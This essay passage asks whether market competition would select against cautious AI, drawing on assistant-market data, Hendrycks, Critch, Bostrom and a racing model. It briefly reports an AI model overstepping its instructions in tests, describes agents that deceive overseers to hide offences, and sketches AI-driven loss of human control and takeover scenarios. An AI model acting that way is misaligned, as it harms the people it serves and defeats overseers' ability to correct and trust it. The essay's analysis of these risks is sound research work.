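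Other evidence so far favors coexistence. Du reports that the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. The index is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so these values correspond to about two equal-sized firms at the start and about five at the end. A market heading for displacement could also become less concentrated for a time, but it would eventually have to become more concentrated again, or at least lose its cautious firms.

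Fradkin's data suggest that several kinds of provider can survive because their models are horizontally differentiated, meaning that at the same price some people would choose one and some another. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 dropped, but Fradkin saw no clear change for DeepSeek, GPT-4o or Llama. Demand for permissive models should be strong on SillyTavern, an app for chatting with fictional characters, yet even it used Claude and DeepSeek more than any other models.

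People who change their main assistant move to several different services. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports that 49 respondents had switched their primary tool to Claude, Gemini, Grok or Mistral, 40 of them from ChatGPT. Only six had chosen Grok, compared with 14 for Claude and 21 for Gemini. The sample is small and came mostly from technology forums, but these switches do not look like a general movement towards the most permissive service.

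Coexistence may not last, because the permissive provider's niche can grow if people start using assistants for more work that cautious systems refuse or check first. If 60% of users, instead of 10%, often ran into refusals that mattered to them, that niche would be most of the market.

### What is known and what is missing

The quantities needed to estimate selection pressure are known to very different degrees.

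| Quantity | What is known | What is missing | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market shares | Estimates from web visits, apps and business spending, which disagree | One measure across websites, apps and business use | A panel of people and firms who share their total use and spending |
| Growth factors | Rough growth for the largest providers | How much came from new users, switchers or heavier use | The same panel, followed for a year or more |
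| Permissiveness | Refusal rates for some models on particular tests | A common score for the products people actually use | A fixed set of borderline requests and agent tasks, repeated every few months |
| Policy changes | Published rules, and before-and-after tests of a few models | Why each provider made each change | Internal records, plus tests that include harmful and harmless requests |
| Effect of a refusal on the next message | Kireyev's estimates, mostly for older models | Estimates for current consumer products | The same method applied to companies' own logs |
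| Effect of refusals on churn | Almost nothing public | Cancellations caused by refusals | A random trial of stricter and looser versions |
| Selection gradient for permissiveness | Nothing reliable | Growth when only permissiveness differs | The same model offered with different safety filters |

A company could run the randomized trial using only harmless requests, but the trial would have to be fairly large. If 5% of customers cancel each month, the company would need about 30,000 accounts in each group to reliably detect a rise to 5.5%. That is a tiny fraction of the accounts at a service with hundreds of millions of users.

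The company could also adapt Kireyev's method to its existing logs. It would record whether each user was still a customer three months later, instead of whether they sent another message. Since most people have many conversations in that time, it would compare users who happened to get more refusals than their requests would normally draw with those who got fewer. Labelling refusals costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, or about $300 for a million.

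Outside researchers could compare companies that host the same open-weight model with different safety filters, since capability is nearly constant across hosts and prices are public. With enough hosts, they could send each one the same borderline requests and check whether the more permissive hosts grew faster than stricter ones with similar prices and speeds. The result would apply mainly to developers, who are most of these hosts' customers.

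Retention data would help show whether a model's growth is lasting or comes from curiosity. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, follows groups of users over time and identifies "foundational cohorts" that keep using a particular model. Researchers could add a permissiveness score for each model and see whether people who start using a permissive model stay longer than those who start using a cautious one of similar price and quality.

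None of these tests would show why a provider changed its rules. Researchers would also need to know what information managers had before they decided. If a company loosened a rule a month after its managers saw internal data linking refusals to cancellations, competition for users would be a likely cause.

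## Whether the pressure would carry over to superintelligence

Even if a company ran such a trial and found that users leave cautious assistants because of their caution, the competitiveness objection would still have to show that the same pressure would act on superintelligent systems. Both sides argue this last step from theory, and the assistant market is evidence about it only where the market resembles what the theories describe.

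### Why the pressure might carry over

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety imagines companies giving AI agents broad goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, with limits such as "don't break the law". A less responsible company only tells its agent not to get caught. That agent has all the law-abiding agent's options, plus a few profitable illegal ones, so Hendrycks expects it to do better overall. Like the law-abiding agent, a value-conservative AI gives up options that its rivals keep.

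An agent can also lose customers because of its extra options. A shop owner would not hire a bookkeeper who would steal whenever it was safe, even if the bookkeeper had never had the chance. Companies have similar reasons to avoid an agent that oversteps its instructions, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in OpenAI's tests. But this preference protects cautious systems only while customers can tell which systems are cautious. Hendrycks expects the most successful agents to deceive people, and an agent that hid its offenses would keep its extra options without losing customers.

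Hendrycks also expects people to inspect an agent's work carefully at first, then stop after months in which nothing needed correcting, much as experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically. Eventually AIs would design the next AIs, and people would have little influence over their traits. This could happen without any AI wanting to spread. Hendrycks calls behavior selfish if it helps an AI spread at people's expense, whatever the AI intends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the word even to an AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand.

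His historical evidence is that developers have repeatedly given up safety properties for performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself and could master other games, but its reasoning was much harder to follow. This shows that developers will trade transparency for ability. It is weaker evidence about whether they will give up abstention, because they have since added refusals and approval prompts, which Deep Blue never had.

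Web browsers, another of his examples, show how a trait can disappear even if the company behind it survives. Microsoft stopped users from removing Internet Explorer, but they still switched to browsers that were faster and worked with more websites. Microsoft then moved to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. A cautious AI developer might also stay in business by copying its rivals, so even if today's cautious companies survive, value-conservative AI might not.

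Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues that competition could have this effect even if no particular company or AI was responsible. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he tells a story about software that learns to manage companies:

1. Companies that let the software make decisions outperform those that don't, so nearly all of them adopt it.
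2. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another, because they negotiate faster than people can.
3. They sell so much so cheaply that nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered.
4. They eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch then varies the story so that engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate themselves instead of losing business to digital currencies, but the ending is the same. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, where one person can wander off without changing where the group goes. A developer that built a value-conservative AI on its own would be like that person. Governments might not help either, because in one version of the story, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and grow rich, while strict countries have to loosen their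 rules or lose influence.

One reviewer of the essay objected that Critch assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may resist. The assistant market supports this objection, since few enterprise teams change model providers in a given year. Critch also needs to explain why a company with a careful AI could not automate as quickly and keep serving its owners. A value-conservative AI might be slower because people disagree about automation itself. If replacing every manager were an unclear case, the AI would wait while its rivals went ahead.

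Another, simpler reason to expect more pressure later is that the gains from acting grow as systems become more capable, so small losses today could become large ones. People could lose far more if a superintelligence abstains from the gene therapy than a user loses when an assistant refuses to write a joke. If an agent abstains on 2% of its tasks and loses half the value of each, it loses about 1% of its total output. If it later abstains on 20% of tasks because more of its work is unprecedented, it loses 10%, and more if those tasks are the most valuable ones.

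Asking for permission could also become a greater disadvantage. Hendrycks notes that computer processors run at least a million times faster than neurons. If a system could also think a million times faster than a person, it could do about 19 years' worth of human thinking during a ten-minute wait for an answer. The system could do other work in the meantime, but any work that depended on the answer would have to wait while a rival continued.

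### What could stop or weaken it

Selection requires competitors, and a superintelligence might have none. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, and says it could prevent any threat to its own supremacy. One could form if a developer gained a decisive lead in AI and used its technology to stop everyone else from catching up. A value-conservative AI in that position could abstain for a century without losing ground, because it would have no rival.

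Hendrycks doubts that one system will get so far ahead. He expects AI agents to improve gradually and spread widely, with armies, companies and individuals each adapting agents to their own needs. A population of specialized agents can also do many jobs at once. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, partly because human societies have grown from bands into nation states and international organizations. That trend took thousands of years, and AI systems might compete a great deal before a singleton formed.

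A singleton would also have to be cautious from the start. If competition decides which developer becomes dominant, the winner may be the one that took the fewest precautions, and nobody could overtake it afterwards. Bostrom points out that people can leave a badly run country or copy a better neighbor, but they could do neither under a bad singleton. A value-conservative AI would also be at a disadvantage in becoming the singleton, because it would have to ask before stopping all other systems from catching up, since people would disagree deeply about whether it should. A permissive rival might go ahead without asking.

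Bostrom's definition includes a democratic world government or even a shared moral code, so selection could end without handing power to one machine. Suppose that most companies adopt a code under which they give better terms to others that follow it. Without the code, a permissive system would grow by 12% a year and a cautious one by 10%. If exclusion from these deals lowers the permissive system's growth by three percentage points, the cautious one grows faster. Joining then benefits every company, even those that don't care about the code's purpose. The code changes which traits help a system spread, which Bostrom calls reshaping the "fitness function".

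Laws can have the same effect if regulators can detect violations and companies cannot escape by moving abroad. Hendrycks agrees that global coordination could prevent natural selection among AIs, though he calls the coordination required unprecedented. Critch does not think all competition is harmful, and he supports proposals for companies to compete at finding better ways to regulate AI.

Selection would also be weak if caution barely reduced a far more capable system's performance. Suppose a system can generate ten plans, with values drawn at random between 0 and 1, and people disagree about nine of them. The best of the ten averages 0.91 and the one plan that everyone accepts averages 0.50, so caution reduces the value by almost half. A more capable system might generate 1,000 plans, with people disagreeing about 900 of them. Its best plan averages 0.999 and the best of the 100 acceptable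 ones averages 0.990, so caution reduces the value by less than 1%.

That result depends on plans having a maximum value. If there is no maximum, and a few plans are worth far more than the others, the disadvantage of caution may never shrink. Under one common distribution (a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2), having ten times as many plans typically makes the best one about three times as good, whether the cautious system starts with ten plans or a million. Some of the best plans may also be disputed because nobody has tried them and people have had little chance to agree about them. The disagreement about how large the disadvantage would be therefore depends largely on how much better the best disputed plan would be than the best accepted one.

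Caution also matters less if it limits what a system does with its resources but not how it gets them. Better solar panels and cheaper antibiotics could earn a lot of money without controversy. If controversial work supplied only a twentieth of a rival's 12% annual growth, the cautious system would still grow by 11.4% a year. After fifty years the rival would have about 1.3 times as much as the cautious system, compared with two and a half times as much if the cautious system grew by 10% a year.

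Hendrycks argues that humanity would lose little in the very long run by slowing down AI, at worst a few galaxies it might otherwise have colonized for each year of delay. That is a good reason for everyone to wait together, but it does not help a developer that waits while others continue.

### The racing model

How much caution a developer can afford may depend on how far ahead it is. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of teams competing to create the first powerful AI. It has four main quantities:

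- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- *s* is the safety level that a team chooses, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- *e* is enmity, from 0 if a team does not care who succeeds to 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, where *c* is a team's capability and *s* is the probability that its AI works safely rather than causing a disaster. Precautions therefore slow a team down. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

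If everyone knows everyone else's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, written Δ. The race settles into an equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing its own choice, when the leader's safety is:

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to it, and letting the leader win only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it would cut its precautions and win.

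If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the second team would have to set its safety level below 0.2 to win. Winning that way would be worth slightly less than the 0.2 it gets by letting the leader win, so it has no reason to try. The leader can therefore win with a safety level of 0.4, which still leaves a 60% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5, it could win with complete safety.

The paper compares races between two and five teams at enmities of 1 and 0.5. Setting µ to 2 in its formulas gives these chances of disaster:

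| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Enmity between teams, additional teams, and information about capability all make these races more dangerous. When teams know nothing about capability, a small cut in precautions adds only a small chance of winning, but when two teams know they are close, the same cut can decide the race. More teams can slightly reduce the risk, however, if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough. In that case only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

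Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they left out much of what happens in a real race, where teams may have only a rough idea of each other's progress, dislike some rivals more than others and be unsure how safe their own systems are. Critch mentions later policy research with historical examples of races "to the top and middle" on safety and a prediction that competition will work differently in different industries.

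A reader in an online discussion of the model, *ai arms race*, argued that teams need some safety to build an AI that works in the real world. In the model, precautions only slow teams down. If the first 0.4 of safety also made the system work better, no team would choose less than 0.4, however close the race was.

The same reader suggested adding a government regulator. Suppose enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.2, so the leader can normally choose a safety level of only 0.2 without risking being overtaken. If a regulator held every team to at least 0.5, the leader could choose 0.7, because the second team could not legally go low enough to overtake it. A minimum standard can therefore make the leader safer than the standard requires.

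In this model, the competition ends when the first AI is finished, which is the main problem with using it to support the competitiveness objection. A team could lose because building a value-conservative AI takes longer, but once the system existed, the race would be over and its abstentions could not affect the result. The argument from reinvested gains is about what happens afterwards, and it requires several superintelligent systems to keep competing, which is closer to the world Critch describes.

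### Why close rivals say little about a large lead

The leading assistants are similar enough that many customers can switch without losing much. If the lead is close to zero, the racing model predicts that the leader will take almost no precautions, unless the teams hardly care who wins. Today's developers are far more cautious than that, probably because the assistant market lacks the model's single decisive prize, and losing some customers is much less serious than losing a race that can't be rerun.

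The assistant market also has no developer with a large lead, so it cannot show how such a developer would behave. Suppose that complete safety takes a year longer than no safety at all. Between bitter rivals with an enmity of 1, a team that is one month ahead can take only a twelfth of the full precautions without falling behind, but a team that is a year ahead can take all of them. Evidence from companies a month apart would therefore greatly overstate the pressure on a team with a year's lead. Anthropic's revised safety policy similarly makes the company's willingness to pause depend on having a significant lead.

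The comparison can also mislead in the other direction. If assistant companies lost hardly any users by being cautious, that would not show that two governments would stay careful in the last month of a race for military dominance.

A large lead makes a team safer only if the team knows about it. In the model, a team that knows only its own capability bases its safety level on that capability alone. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team with capability *c* chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/2, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a capability of 1 would therefore choose 0.5 even if its rival had a capability of only 0.1, although that lead would have allowed it to choose 0.9. Because knowing about a rival can make a particular leader much safer, the paper's results on information apply only to the average risk.

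### Five differences from the assistant market

Consumers and businesses decide which assistants grow, but governments, AI laboratories and AI systems themselves may decide which superintelligent systems do. A consumer who chooses a cautious assistant risks a little inconvenience, while a government that chooses a cautious system might fear losing a war. An AI that hires other AIs might compare their speed and results more strictly than a person would, though a refusal would not annoy it. The market record therefore probably understates the pressure toward permissive superintelligence. But a few governments could agree to remove that pressure, which millions of subscribers could not easily do, and one government's decision could matter more than any average of users' choices.

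Most of the market evidence also concerns assistants that refuse to produce content, whereas a value-conservative AI would abstain from new options. Such an AI would have no reason to refuse plainly harmless questions, so the evidence overstates how often it would annoy people. But no user today has lost a cure for depression because an assistant was unsure what humanity would want, so the evidence understates how much people could lose from each abstention. The understatement is probably the larger error if the best plans are usually disputed.

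Permissive assistants often let users gain while other people bear the harm. Someone who writes scam emails with an uncensored model, for example, profits at the victims' expense. If a superintelligent system caused a global catastrophe, the people who chose it would suffer too, which gives them a reason to be careful that the scammer lacks. In this respect, the market record therefore overstates the pressure, at least for dangers that the people choosing believe in. But their own exposure would not make them perfectly careful. Every team in the racing model suffers fully from a disaster, yet two bitter rivals that know each other's capability still accept a 42% risk when µ is 2. Some harms would also fall on others, since patients who chose the gene therapy would pass its effects on grief to their children.

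Selection also needs repeated rounds of competition. Suppose that 1% of systems are permissive, and that in each round their numbers grow by 1% more than those of cautious systems. Permissive systems would need about 460 rounds to reach half of the population. At one round every three months, as with quarterly model releases, that would take about 115 years. Hendrycks thinks that AIs could pass through many generations in minutes, and at one round per minute the same shift would take less than eight hours. If he is right, the market record greatly understates the pressure.

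A round of selection ends only when some systems have gained more resources than others. A program can rewrite its own code in a second, but it may need months to find out whether its new drug sells. Selection also needs variation. Hendrycks cites a theorem from evolutionary biology that populations adapt faster when their members differ more. If a value-conservative AI copied itself exactly, there would be no selection among the copies, although they would still compete with other systems. If the first superintelligence became a singleton, there would be no further rounds, and the market record would overstate the later pressure.

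The last difference is that assistant users can multi-home, taking a refused request to another assistant while still using the cautious one. A country might not be able to do this with superintelligent systems. If a permissive system gained control of its power grid or weapons, the country could not easily go back to the cautious one. The market record therefore understates how completely a cautious system could lose. Even keeping both systems would not always solve the problem. If a country used a cautious AI for nearly all medicine and a permissive one only for the gene therapy, later generations would still inherit the genetic changes.

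### What one permissive system could do

A small permissive rival does little damage to the leading AI assistant. If Grok attracts 2% of chatbot visits, ChatGPT can keep serving its customers much as before. But a superintelligent system with 2% of the world's computing power might be able to design a pathogen that kills most people. The cautious systems could then have nearly all the customers and still fail to prevent a catastrophe.

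With superintelligence, the most dangerous system matters more than the average one. If each of ten developers independently had a 2% chance of releasing a catastrophic system in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be about 18%. Users moving from one provider to another would barely change that figure unless it changed how many dangerous systems existed. Uncensored models account for a tiny share of downloads, which is good evidence that they are not displacing cautious ones, but a small share would not prevent a catastrophe if one copy of a sufficiently capable model were enough to cause it. The developer of such a model also would not need customers, since a government or a wealthy individual could fund it.

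Cautious systems with 98% of the computing power might be able to defend against one permissive system by looking for attacks, developing vaccines and repairing vulnerable software. Their success would depend largely on whether attack is easier than defense. For example, they could send a vaccine design to every country in seconds, but manufacturing billions of doses would take much longer, and a pathogen could spread in the meantime.

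A value-conservative AI could respond immediately to some threats, such as a deadly pathogen, because almost everyone would want it to stop them. Decisions made before an attack would be harder. Inspecting every large data center might prevent one, but people disagree about surveillance, so the AI would have to ask first. Its owners could reduce the delay by deciding in advance what it may do in an emergency, as legislators do for police and firefighters. But they would probably fail to anticipate some threats, and a rival that knew the rules could look for attacks they didn't cover.

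The racing model assumes that only the first AI matters, so it leaves out the danger that a careful team wins with a completely safe system and a slower team finishes a dangerous one a year later. Bostrom's singleton could prevent this, but only by controlling what everyone else built, which would be disastrous if the singleton had bad aims.

The objection that a single developer could defect is therefore separate from the objection that value-conservative AI would lose users. It could be correct even if every customer preferred caution. Loosening a cautious system in response to a reckless rival would not answer it, because that would add a second source of danger unless the change also made the system better at stopping the first.
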